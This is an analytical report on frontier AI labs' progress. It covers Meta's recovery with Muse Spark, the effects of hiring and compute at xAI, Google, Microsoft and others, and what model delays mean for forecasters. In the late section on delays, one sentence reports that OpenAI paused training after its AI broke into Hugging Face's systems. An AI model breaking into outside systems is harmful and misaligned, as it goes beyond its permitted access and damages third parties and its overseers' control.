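The November scores come from a new edition of the index, so they shouldn't be subtracted from those in the table. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November. The conversion from points to months may be changing too. According to Globaia's summary, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 29 points a year since October 2025 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, up from 15. At the faster rate, a five-point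 gap is two months of progress, but Meta would have to improve twice as fast as before to keep the gap from growing.

### The tenfold saving in compute

When Meta released Muse Spark, it reported that its rebuilt pretraining methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, which is its strongest technical evidence of a recovery. Meta had spent nine months changing the model's design, the way training adjusts the parameters, and the selection of data.

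To measure the saving, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to training compute. It used the curve to estimate how much compute the new recipe would need to match Maverick, then compared this with what the old recipe needed. Epoch AI estimates that Maverick took 2.2×10²⁴ operations to train, so the new recipe would need about 2×10²³ or fewer.

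The comparison is reasonable because it measures recipes at equal performance and doesn't depend on how large Muse Spark is. But Meta chose the tests used to measure performance, and a different set could give a different ratio. Meta also published only the combined effect of its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a new design or better data accounted for most of the improvement. The comparison covers pretraining and provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, where Muse Spark differed most from Maverick.

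By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a tenfold reduction in the compute needed for pretraining corresponds to a gain of 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points, on the ECI. Muse Spark scored 19.5 points higher than Maverick, so better pretraining could account for much of the gain if Meta used roughly as much compute as before. At the recent rate of progress, a 15-point gain takes almost 13 months.

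Whether that was unusually fast depends on how quickly other developers were improving. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, then Meta progressed at about the normal rate in the year between the two models. If it rises 3.5 times a year, the same gain would normally take 22 months. Meta was also catching up, which is easier than making the same gain at the frontier.

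Meta's own history is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1, which nearly matched the frontier in July 2024, took 3.8×10²⁵ operations to train. Maverick scored four points higher with about a seventeenth of that compute. So the Llama 4 team, which Zuckerberg decided to rebuild, had made a similar efficiency gain in about eight months. This comparison overstates Maverick's efficiency because it leaves out the compute used to train Behemoth, the model Maverick was distilled from. Even so, a tenfold reduction in compute isn't strong evidence that the new team was better than the old one at improving efficiency. The old team's main failures were that it had no reasoning model and that its largest model didn't turn out well.

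### What explains the recovery

Meta's best score rose by 22.1 points from August 2025 to August 2026. The comparison group, seven other developers that had also started behind, gained 12.5 points on average, and Anthropic gained the most of them, with 18.0. Meta therefore gained 9.6 points more than the group's average, or about eight months of progress. This difference is a rough estimate of the gain that needs explaining.

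Much of that extra gain came from Meta's late move to reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3 model scored 133.1 in December 2024, almost exactly what Maverick scored the following April. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made from V3 by reinforcement learning. R1 scored 139.7, which was 6.6 points more than V3, with about 6 per cent more training compute by Epoch AI's estimates. DeepSeek published both the method and the model. In August 2025 Meta had still not released a reasoning model, while at least five of the seven other followers had. Meta could therefore still gain perhaps 6.6 points from a method that most of the others had already used.

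Subtracting the points that reasoning added to V3 leaves 3.0 points, or about two and a half months, for everything else specific to Meta, including the new staff, the restart and any unusual growth in compute. The seven other companies' gains typically differed from their average by about 4 points, so a remainder of 3 points could easily be chance. The subtraction is crude, since reasoning might have added more or less to Maverick than it did to V3. It also stops in August and leaves out Muse Wonder. But it means that the eight-month figure far overestimates what Meta's purchases had achieved by August.

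Meta's earlier record also makes the recovery look less surprising. At release, Llama 3 was 5.1 points behind the best model, Llama 3.1 was 1.0 behind and Llama 4 was 11.6 behind, an average of 5.9. Muse Spark was 6.0 behind, so a forecast that ignored the hiring and assumed Meta would return to its average gap would have predicted its score almost exactly. Three releases are a small sample, and the frontier now moves faster, so holding the same gap takes more progress each year than it did in 2024. Still, before-and-after comparisons exaggerate most when the change follows an unusually bad result, and Meta's purchases came straight after Llama 4, its worst result for almost two years.

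Rivals' published models helped Meta more directly. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen in training Avocado. A developer can have a strong model write worked answers and train its own model on them, which takes much less work than discovering how to produce such answers. But the best downloadable model from those three families that Epoch AI had scored by then, a version of Qwen3, has a score of 144.8, and Muse Spark scored almost 8 points higher. Copying could have helped Meta with much of the improvement from Llama 4 to Muse Spark, but the rest required either its own research or learning from stronger models that it couldn't download.

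Thinking Machines, the start-up that lost Tulloch to Meta, began in early 2025 with no earlier model of its own and raised about $2 billion that summer. In July 2026 its best model, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, compared with 154.3 for Muse Spark 1.1. This put a new company with a small fraction of Meta's budget less than four months behind Meta. The comparison suggests that in mid-2026 a company could get most of the way to Meta's level with good researchers and public knowledge, without spending $72 billion a year. It doesn't show that talent was unimportant, because Thinking Machines also employed experienced people from OpenAI.

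The main reason to credit the new staff is that they had built reasoning models at OpenAI and Google, while Meta had none. They arrived between June and August 2025, about when Meta began the nine-month rebuild that ended in Muse Spark. DeepSeek's paper had already made the outline of the method public, but the recruits' experience could still have saved Meta much trial and error. The Llama 4 team had access to the same paper and hadn't released a reasoning model by the time Zuckerberg replaced its leaders. But that team had only a few months after the paper's publication, and it might well have released one later in 2025. The two-and-a-half-month remainder is between the middle and high cases in the earlier hiring example, but with this much uncertainty the agreement means little.

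Zuckerberg and Wang give much of the credit to talent and to the decision to start again. Both men have an interest in that explanation, and they gave it on the day of a successful launch. Starting again left Meta without a new flagship for a year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote in July 2026 that rebuilding a whole team "obviously comes with some short term setbacks". It judged that Meta's setbacks were over and that the company might overtake Google within six months. A restart can be worth the delay if the old recipe has reached a dead end, as Behemoth's troubles suggest. Meta could have restarted with its existing staff, but managers who have spent two years on a recipe are often reluctant to abandon it, and the newcomers had no such attachment.

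More compute explains little of Meta's gain on other companies with Muse Spark. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of Meta's laboratory grew fourfold in 2025, about as much as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's. Meta also had enough chips in 2024 and early 2025 to train Llama 3.1 and Behemoth, so a lack of capacity did not hold Llama 4 back.

The evidence on compute is better for Muse Wonder, because Meta compared two of its own recent models. It ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort on two sets of tasks, one similar to what it had trained the models for after pretraining, and one it had not targeted. At the same score on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than the trend for Muse Spark would predict. Meta attributes this to larger and stronger base models, which are the models as they are after pretraining.

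The laboratory's leaders and general approach were much the same for both models, so comparing them partly separates the effect of researchers from that of compute. The separation is incomplete because a "stronger" base may come from a better recipe as well as from more compute, and because Meta picked both sets of tasks. The result also implies that some of the Muse Spark series' benchmark scores overstated how well it would handle new kinds of work. This fits the uneven progress over the summer, when the models gained much more on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI.

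Public evidence isn't enough to separate the effects of the new staff, the restart and the extra money. The people Meta hired designed the new recipe, and Wang made both the hiring and the restart part of one plan. Meta spent the extra money partly because Zuckerberg trusted the new team, and a large supply of chips was probably one reason researchers agreed to join. Meta could make the effects easier to separate by publishing how much of the tenfold saving came from each change to the recipe, and which changes its recruits had brought with them. It has little reason to do so, since these details would also help its competitors.

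## Other companies that bought people or capacity

Within about a year, Meta hired researchers and bought a stake in a supplier and a huge number of chips, so nobody can trace its recovery to any one of these. Among other companies, xAI spent mainly on computing capacity, while Google, Microsoft and Amazon hired the leaders of start-ups. Investors funded two new laboratories, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, largely because of who had founded them. Apple had far more money than it spent on AI. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less money than its rivals.

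### xAI and its compute

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven co-founders, many of them former researchers at DeepMind, Google and OpenAI. The company built its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in a disused factory in Memphis and had it running in 122 days, compared with 16 months for the first Stargate building in Abilene.

xAI used these chips for very large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5×10²⁶ operations to train. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data it scores 147.1 on the ECI, the same as OpenAI's o3, which was twelve weeks older. A company that had started from nothing 28 months earlier had almost caught up with the leaders. Its success was brief, because OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later and scored 150.0.

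GPT-5 also took much less compute. Epoch AI estimates 6.6×10²⁵ operations, so Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much, yet it scored 2.9 points lower. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 7.6 times the compute adds 6.5 × ln 7.6, or about 13 points. With GPT-5's compute, xAI's methods would therefore have produced a model scoring about 134, close to Meta's disappointing Llama 4. The frontier rises 13 points in about 11 months, so xAI seems to have made up for nearly a year of missing research with one very large training run. Epoch AI labels both compute estimates speculative, and an error in either would greatly change this figure.

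This kind of advantage is hard to repeat because the next training run has to be several times larger again. Grok 4.3, which xAI released in beta in April 2026, scored only 1.8 points more than Grok 4. The best score of any model had risen by almost 11 points in the nine months between the two releases, and xAI was now about eight months behind. Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was much better. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gives it a score of 54, compared with 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. By August the company, now called SpaceXAI, was 6.3 points behind on the ECI, or about five months.

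xAI's founders were leaving throughout this period. Six of the twelve had left by February 2026, and press reports in late March said the last of Musk's eleven co-founders had gone. xAI released the weak Grok 4.3 within weeks and the stronger Grok 4.5 within four months, so the timing doesn't show that the departures made either model better or worse. Both models presumably include work the founders did before they left.

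Colossus 1 was less useful for training than its size suggested. xAI had merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, and SpaceX planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other sites working together. According to 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, the other two sites were more than 10 miles away, and ageing network equipment worsened the delays between the sites. The article also reports that Colossus 1 contained several generations of Nvidia chips, while the newer sites mostly used one. Mixing generations slows training because faster chips have to wait for slower ones when they work in step.

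Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, says SpaceX decided that fixing these problems was worth less than the rent Anthropic would pay. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, adds that Anthropic was desperately short of capacity and that SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public, could use the revenue. These explanations are compatible, because a site that is awkward for training one huge model can still serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

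By November, renting out compute had become SpaceX's main business. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that rent now provides more than half of the company's income and that Musk has sidelined Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the last of its order in December, and that Google pays roughly $800 million. Google's payment is somewhat less than the $920 million in its original agreement. According to the same report, Musk told employees that SpaceX was falling behind in AI and that a chip's earnings mattered more than benchmark scores.

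SpaceX hasn't given up on its own models. Its finance chief has denied abandoning Grok, the company keeps its newer sites for its own work, and Musk says it can end the Anthropic agreement early with enough notice. But because SpaceX now rents out chips, its total number of chips no longer indicates how much research it can do. Epoch AI ranked it probably fifth in compute among the largest developers even at the end of 2025, before any of these rentals. xAI stood out for how quickly it built its sites and how much of its compute it put into one model.

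### Google and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in 2021 after it was slow to release a chatbot he had helped build. He and Daniel De Freitas founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, and both founders returned to Google with a team of researchers. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

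Google did very well over the next 15 months, releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro, which set an ECI record, that November. From the dates alone, Shazeer's return would seem like the most successful hire in the industry.

But Google had caught up once before without Shazeer. In May 2024, three months before the deal, one release took Google from about seven months behind the frontier to roughly level with it. Google also fell behind again while Shazeer was there. When he announced on 17 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, Google's best ECI score was 155.1, 6.2 points below the best available. At the usual trend, that is a lag of more than five months.

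In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, Kahn (2026) reports that current and former employees describe Google as bureaucratic and very averse to risk. Shazeer is thought to have made the same complaints in an anonymous memo before he left the first time. If these accounts are right, Shazeer recognized the problem but couldn't fix it after Google rehired him.

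The hiring method described earlier also predicts that the extra labour would have a barely noticeable effect. If about 30 researchers joined a division of 3,000, research labour would rise by 1 per cent. With equal weights on labour and compute and λ at 0.7, progress would speed up by 0.35 per cent, saving little more than a day each year. Google's payment therefore made sense only if Shazeer's judgement, or his knowledge of what to try next, was worth much more than his working hours. The public record can't rule that out, because Google might have fallen further behind without him.

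Google kept Shazeer for less than two years, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). The $2.7 billion price works out to about $120 million for each of his 22 months there, although it also covered the licence and the rest of the team. Within days, the Nobel laureate John Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Kahn reports that Google's shares fell by more than 5 per cent the following Monday and links the fall to the two departures, but stock markets were falling worldwide at about the same time.

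Google has continued to release models since Shazeer left, including Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis described its releases as coming faster. Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top two places on the Artificial Analysis index. Any effect of Shazeer's departure would be hard to see so soon, because much of the research behind these models was probably done while he was at Google.

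### Microsoft, Amazon and the teams they hired

In March 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million to license Inflection AI's technology and hire most of its staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Seventeen months later, Microsoft announced the new group's first major models. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the company's view that they performed as well as the world's best. The language model, MAI-1-preview, entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place, well below that level.

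Microsoft started slowly partly because, until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train by itself. It also had less reason to hurry than Meta did, because it could sell and use OpenAI's models. In June 2026, Microsoft released its first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. Suleyman (2026) says in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that people preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, and that Microsoft trained it without using answers generated by other companies' models.

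Human preference doesn't convert into an ECI score, but Sonnet 4.6's score of 153.4 gives a rough idea of Microsoft's position. If MAI-Thinking-1 would score the same, Microsoft was six to seven months behind the frontier in June. Microsoft runs one of the world's largest clouds but used little of that capacity for this model. It pretrained the base model, which has 35 billion active parameters (those used for each token), on about 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 6.3×10²⁴ operations, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

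Microsoft's next base model seems much closer to OpenAI's. In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which retells a Business Insider report, adds that he based the comparison on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. A new developer without such a partner could not check its progress so precisely.

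Suleyman's public comparison in November was more modest. OpenAI had proposed that developers publish their models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's model, which Suleyman described as "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Microsoft is therefore close, in pretraining only, to a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

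Much of the fourfold saving in compute could reflect MAI-Base-2's later date. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, a fourfold saving takes about seven months. If it rises 3.5-fold a year, the same saving takes about 13 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 three months before Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, and must have finished its base model some time before that.

Microsoft's November releases compete mainly on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) states that its coding model reaches 98 per cent of the quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. By the company's figures, the model is slightly behind the best coding models.

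Microsoft's models of late 2026 came from a combination of the Inflection deal, later hires, new chips and a changed contract. Since that deal, Microsoft has hired other senior people, including Ali Farhadi, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes him as the leader of the team building Microsoft's frontier models, with self-sufficiency as the long-term aim.

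Amazon's deal with Adept, a start-up building software that operates other software, had narrower results. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and several colleagues in June 2024. It launched the Nova family of language models that December, but an older Amazon group had started building them before Luan arrived. Luan's own laboratory continued the team's previous specialty and released Nova Act, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser, in March 2025, nine months after the hiring.

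The Adept deal didn't make Amazon a leading developer of general models. Amazon wasn't among the six laboratories with a model above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, and Luan had announced in February that he was leaving. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it access to a frontier model, so it relied less on its own. A forecaster who expected Amazon to reach the frontier soon because of the Adept deal would have misunderstood the deal's purpose.

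### New laboratories with famous founders

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI raised $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion the following spring, at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta tried to buy the company and, when that failed, hired Gross in mid-2025. Sutskever took over as chief executive.

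SSI announced at the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before then. Despite $3 billion in funding and a famous founder, it released no model in 2024 or 2025, its first 18 months, and it was not among Artificial Analysis' six leading laboratories in July 2026. This isn't evidence that its research has failed, because the company never planned to compete for a place in such rankings.

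Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a group of former colleagues. The company raised $2 billion but lost several of its founders. After Tulloch moved to Meta, Barret Zoph, its technology chief, and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports that Metz then moved to Meta in August.

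Zoph's case shows why a forecaster should look at a recruit's new job as well as their reputation. He had once led post-training research at OpenAI, but according to Kahn he returned to run sales to businesses, and by June he had left again. The six-step hiring method would exclude him at the first step because he wasn't working on the next model.

Thinking Machines still produced a competitive model, Inkling-Small, in July 2026, six months after Zoph and Metz left and 17 months after the company launched. The model was roughly nine to ten months behind the frontier. The departing founders had probably done part of the work, but enough people remained to finish it. A later model, Inkling 2 Mini, scored only 20 on Artificial Analysis' index in November. The company designed it to be small and efficient for its size, so the score is weak evidence of the best that Thinking Machines can do.

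### Apple and DeepSeek

Apple spent too little to show that money can't buy a good model, though it is sometimes cited as proof. Its capital expenditure in the 2025 financial year was about $13 billion, compared with Meta's $72 billion, and Apple spent around $90 billion buying back its own shares. In July 2025 Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who led the team of about 100 people building Apple's models, with a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million. At least three of his colleagues also joined Meta that summer.

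In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models. Bloomberg had reported a price of about $1 billion a year. The departures may have pushed Apple towards this decision, but it had been struggling to deliver a promised version of its assistant, Siri, before Pang left. For a company that sells phones, paying to use a strong model is a sensible alternative to spending tens of billions on its own. Apple's experience shows how vulnerable a small team is to losing people when a rival offers several times the pay, but it doesn't show what large purchases achieve.

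DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 and has said that it recruits mainly recent graduates of Chinese universities. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about 18 months after its founding and four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

The $5.6 million figure that most people quote for DeepSeek is the cost of a single training run. DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the model underneath R1, reports 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used, the run would have taken about 57 days. The paper explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs from the figure, which also leaves out salaries and the cost of serving users. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training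 that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000.

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, 287 times the cost of the V3 training run. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because servers last for years. If these last for four, they cost $400 million a year, and the V3 run would be 1.4 per cent of that. Final runs took a much larger share of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. DeepSeek may have spent unusually heavily on experiments, High-Flyer may have used many of the chips for trading, or the estimate may be too high.

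Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 alone was 45 times even the higher estimate. DeepSeek's V3.2 model came out in December 2025, five months after xAI's Grok 4, and scored half a point less. Epoch AI estimates that training V3.2 took 4.2×10²⁴ operations, about 1/120 of its estimate for Grok 4. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, five months of general progress explains only a factor of about 2.5. The rest would have to come from better methods, from learning from stronger models that others had already released, or from errors in the estimates.

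DeepSeek has remained behind the frontier. V4-Pro scored 149.7 in April 2026, which put it more than eight months behind. By August the company had reduced its gap to 7.3 points, or about six months. A gap of this size is typical for China. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek was also not the strongest Chinese developer by mid-2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July, three points above Grok 4.5.

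### The cases compared

The lags in the table are the ECI gaps in August 2026 divided by the usual trend. The exception is Thinking Machines, whose figure is for July and also uses matching dates. Microsoft, Amazon, SSI and Apple have no comparable score.

| Company | People | Compute | Research organisation beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Twelve founders in 2023, of whom only Musk reportedly remained by March 2026 | Very fast construction; later rented much of it out | None | Near the frontier after 28 months; 5 months behind in August 2026 |
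| Google | Shazeer, De Freitas and a team in 2024; Shazeer left in 2026 | Among the largest | Had already trained frontier models | ECI record after 15 months; 5 months behind in August 2026 |
| Microsoft | Suleyman and most of Inflection in 2024; Farhadi and others later | Huge cloud, small share for its own models at first | Large, but relied on OpenAI for frontier models | Flagship reasoning model after 26 months; base model close to GPT-5.6 Sol's after 31 |
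| Amazon | Luan and part of Adept in 2024; Luan left in 2026 | Huge cloud, much of it for customers | Large, with its own language models | Web agent after 9 months; no general model near the top in July 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Three founders in 2024, one of whom left in 2025 | Rented, amount unknown | None | No published model in its first 18 months |
| Thinking Machines | Former OpenAI staff in 2025; at least three founders left | Rented | None | First scored model after 17 months; 9 to 10 months behind |
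| Apple | Lost the head of its model team and several others in 2025 | Modest for its size | Small team building models for its own devices | Chose Google's Gemini in January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Mostly young researchers hired in China | Far less than the American leaders | AI group inside a hedge fund | R1 after about 18 months; 6 months behind in August 2026 |

### What eight cases can establish

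A few cases can disprove a universal rule, even if such cases are rare. Microsoft and Amazon had enormous computing capacity for years without producing a leading model, so capacity alone isn't enough. DeepSeek came within months of the frontier on a comparatively small budget, so a company can follow closely without spending tens of billions of dollars. Thinking Machines and SpaceXAI both released better models after founders left, so losing founders doesn't necessarily stop progress.

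New groups also take a fairly consistent time to produce their first seriously competitive model. Counting from founding or hiring, Thinking Machines took 17 months, DeepSeek about 18, Microsoft 26 and xAI 28. Meta released Muse Spark about ten months after announcing its new laboratory, but it already had large clusters and years of experience with language models. For a company starting without a working frontier team, 18 to 30 months is a reasonable first estimate, though probably too optimistic because it includes only groups that finished a model. SSI took longer than 18 months to publish anything, and other start-ups gave up.

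The departures may not show a pattern. Of the three leaders who joined Google, Microsoft and Amazon through licence-and-hire deals, two left within two years. If each employee has a 30 per cent chance of leaving in that time, roughly the rate in SignalFire's figures for the large developers, at least two out of three would leave by chance about one time in five. Newspapers also report it when a famous researcher resigns, but rarely when one stays. When forecasting, it is safer not to assume that a star hire will still be there for the model after next.

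Other patterns depend on which companies are included and when they are compared. For example, counting Google as a success and SSI as a failure makes an existing research organisation appear essential, although Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had research organisations too. Requiring that the organisation had already trained a frontier model would exclude those three, but it would leave Google as the only example, which is too few to explain the difference.

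The choice of date matters just as much. xAI looked like a great success in July 2025, a disappointment in April 2026 and a respectable follower that August. Google led in November 2025 but was months behind by the following June. The cut-off for success is also arbitrary. If success means being within seven months of the frontier in August 2026, then SpaceXAI, Google and DeepSeek all succeeded. A six-month limit excludes DeepSeek, which was 6.3 months behind.

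Three successes in eight would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9 to 76 per cent even if these companies were a random sample, which they aren't. DeepSeek is famous because it did well, while 01.AI and Baichuan, two Chinese start-ups that also raised large sums, pulled back from building the largest general models. The list also leaves out the companies whose staff the buyers hired. Inflection raised more than $1.3 billion, had well-known founders and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips, but most of its staff left for Microsoft within about two years of its founding. Adept and Character.AI also lost their leaders before they had built a frontier model. Counting these three companies as failures would change the result from three successes in eight to three in eleven.

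A better test would choose the companies before anyone knew their results. It could include every company that, in 2023 or 2024, raised at least $1 billion to train general models or signed a licence-and-hire deal, and record how far each was behind the frontier two years later. Without such a list, the cases here are more useful for checking whether a forecast is possible than for estimating how likely it is. A new laboratory would have to move faster than any of the newcomers here to match the frontier within a year of its first large purchase.

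## What a delayed model tells a forecaster

A report that a model is late is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because good releases often follow such reports. In March 2026 reporters said Meta had delayed its Avocado model until at least May, but Meta released it in April as Muse Spark. Before changing a forecast, it helps to know whether the company really missed a date and, if so, why.

### Checking that the model is late

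Companies often miss release dates they never announced. In 2025 many people expected DeepSeek to release R2, the successor to its R1 reasoning model, in May. techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* (2025) attributes that date to an earlier Reuters report, and Tom's Hardware noted that DeepSeek had not said when R2 would be ready. The missed date is still some evidence of trouble, because Reuters' sources may have known the company's plan. Missing a date that the company promised to customers or investors is stronger evidence. Breaking such a promise is embarrassing and sometimes expensive, so a company that does it probably has a serious problem.

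A company may also release the expected model under another name. DeepSeek updated R1 in late May 2025. In August it released V3.1, which *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* (Goldman, 2025) describes as optimised for Chinese chips. V4-Pro followed in April 2026. Depending on which of these counts as R1's successor, DeepSeek was on time, three months late or eleven months late. It's safer to forecast when a company's best score will reach a given level than when it will release a model with a given name.

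Readers of headlines can also mistake one stage of development for another. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the start of pretraining has moved to January. Anthropic has given no release date for the model, which will need post-training and testing after pretraining ends. Anyone who took January for the launch date would expect the model months too early.

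### Why models arrive late

OpenAI's Orion is the best-known model delayed by disappointing results. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had completed at least two large training runs, each of which took months and fell short of its researchers' hopes. Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024. Many people thought Orion would become GPT-5, but OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5 and didn't release GPT-5 until August.

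A forecaster who judged OpenAI's overall progress by Orion's delay would have underestimated it. In the same month as the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger reasoning model than its first. Reinforcement learning was working better than most people expected, even though larger pretraining runs were yielding less than the company wanted.

Reports on DeepSeek's R2 mostly blame chips for the delay, but they disagree on the details. In retelling The Information's June 2025 story about the stalled model, Tom's Hardware emphasised a shortage of H20s, the chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, while techpartner.news emphasised that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was dissatisfied with R2's performance. In August the *Financial Times*, citing three people, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips and run into persistent technical problems.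 *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) says these problems were the main reason R2 missed its May release. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that Chinese regulators had encouraged the switch to Huawei, and that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

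All three explanations could be true. A shortage of Nvidia chips would have made Huawei's more attractive, and failed runs would have left Liang with a weaker model than he wanted. DeepSeek's research seems to have been sound, since V3.2 nearly matched Grok 4 that December with far less training compute.

Late data centres don't always delay models. The last two buildings at Abilene started work about four months behind schedule, but OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. A developer with several sites can train elsewhere, while one that plans to train its next model at a single new site is much more exposed to delays there. A lack of working chips can also delay a finished model's release. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, Sam Altman wrote that the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run its models. Subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan waited about a week while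 OpenAI added tens of thousands more GPUs.

Governments can delay a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The 19-day withdrawal was not evidence of weak research, because Anthropic had already trained and released both models.

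Developers also stop work for safety reasons, sometimes after an incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had to pause model training after its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace by September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Until the industry has such pacing, outsiders can't build these pauses into a forecast.

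Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks for the sake of security and alignment. The delay didn't follow an incident. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the start had moved from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and limited internal use of one model until the company had tested it further.

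A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic had never published the November date. But the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several of its most senior capability leads, from its core capability teams to alignment, security and related work. It probably wouldn't move that many people just to disguise a normal gap between training runs.

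### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its model that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low.

One stage of one model's development begins six weeks later, but AI systems become dangerously capable only two to three days later, because that depends on all the research done before then, and most of that research continues. Amodei notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The January run can use any improvements to the training recipe that researchers find in the meantime. Capabilities can also improve without a new pretraining run. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*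 (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this as a weakness of his proposal to limit pretraining.

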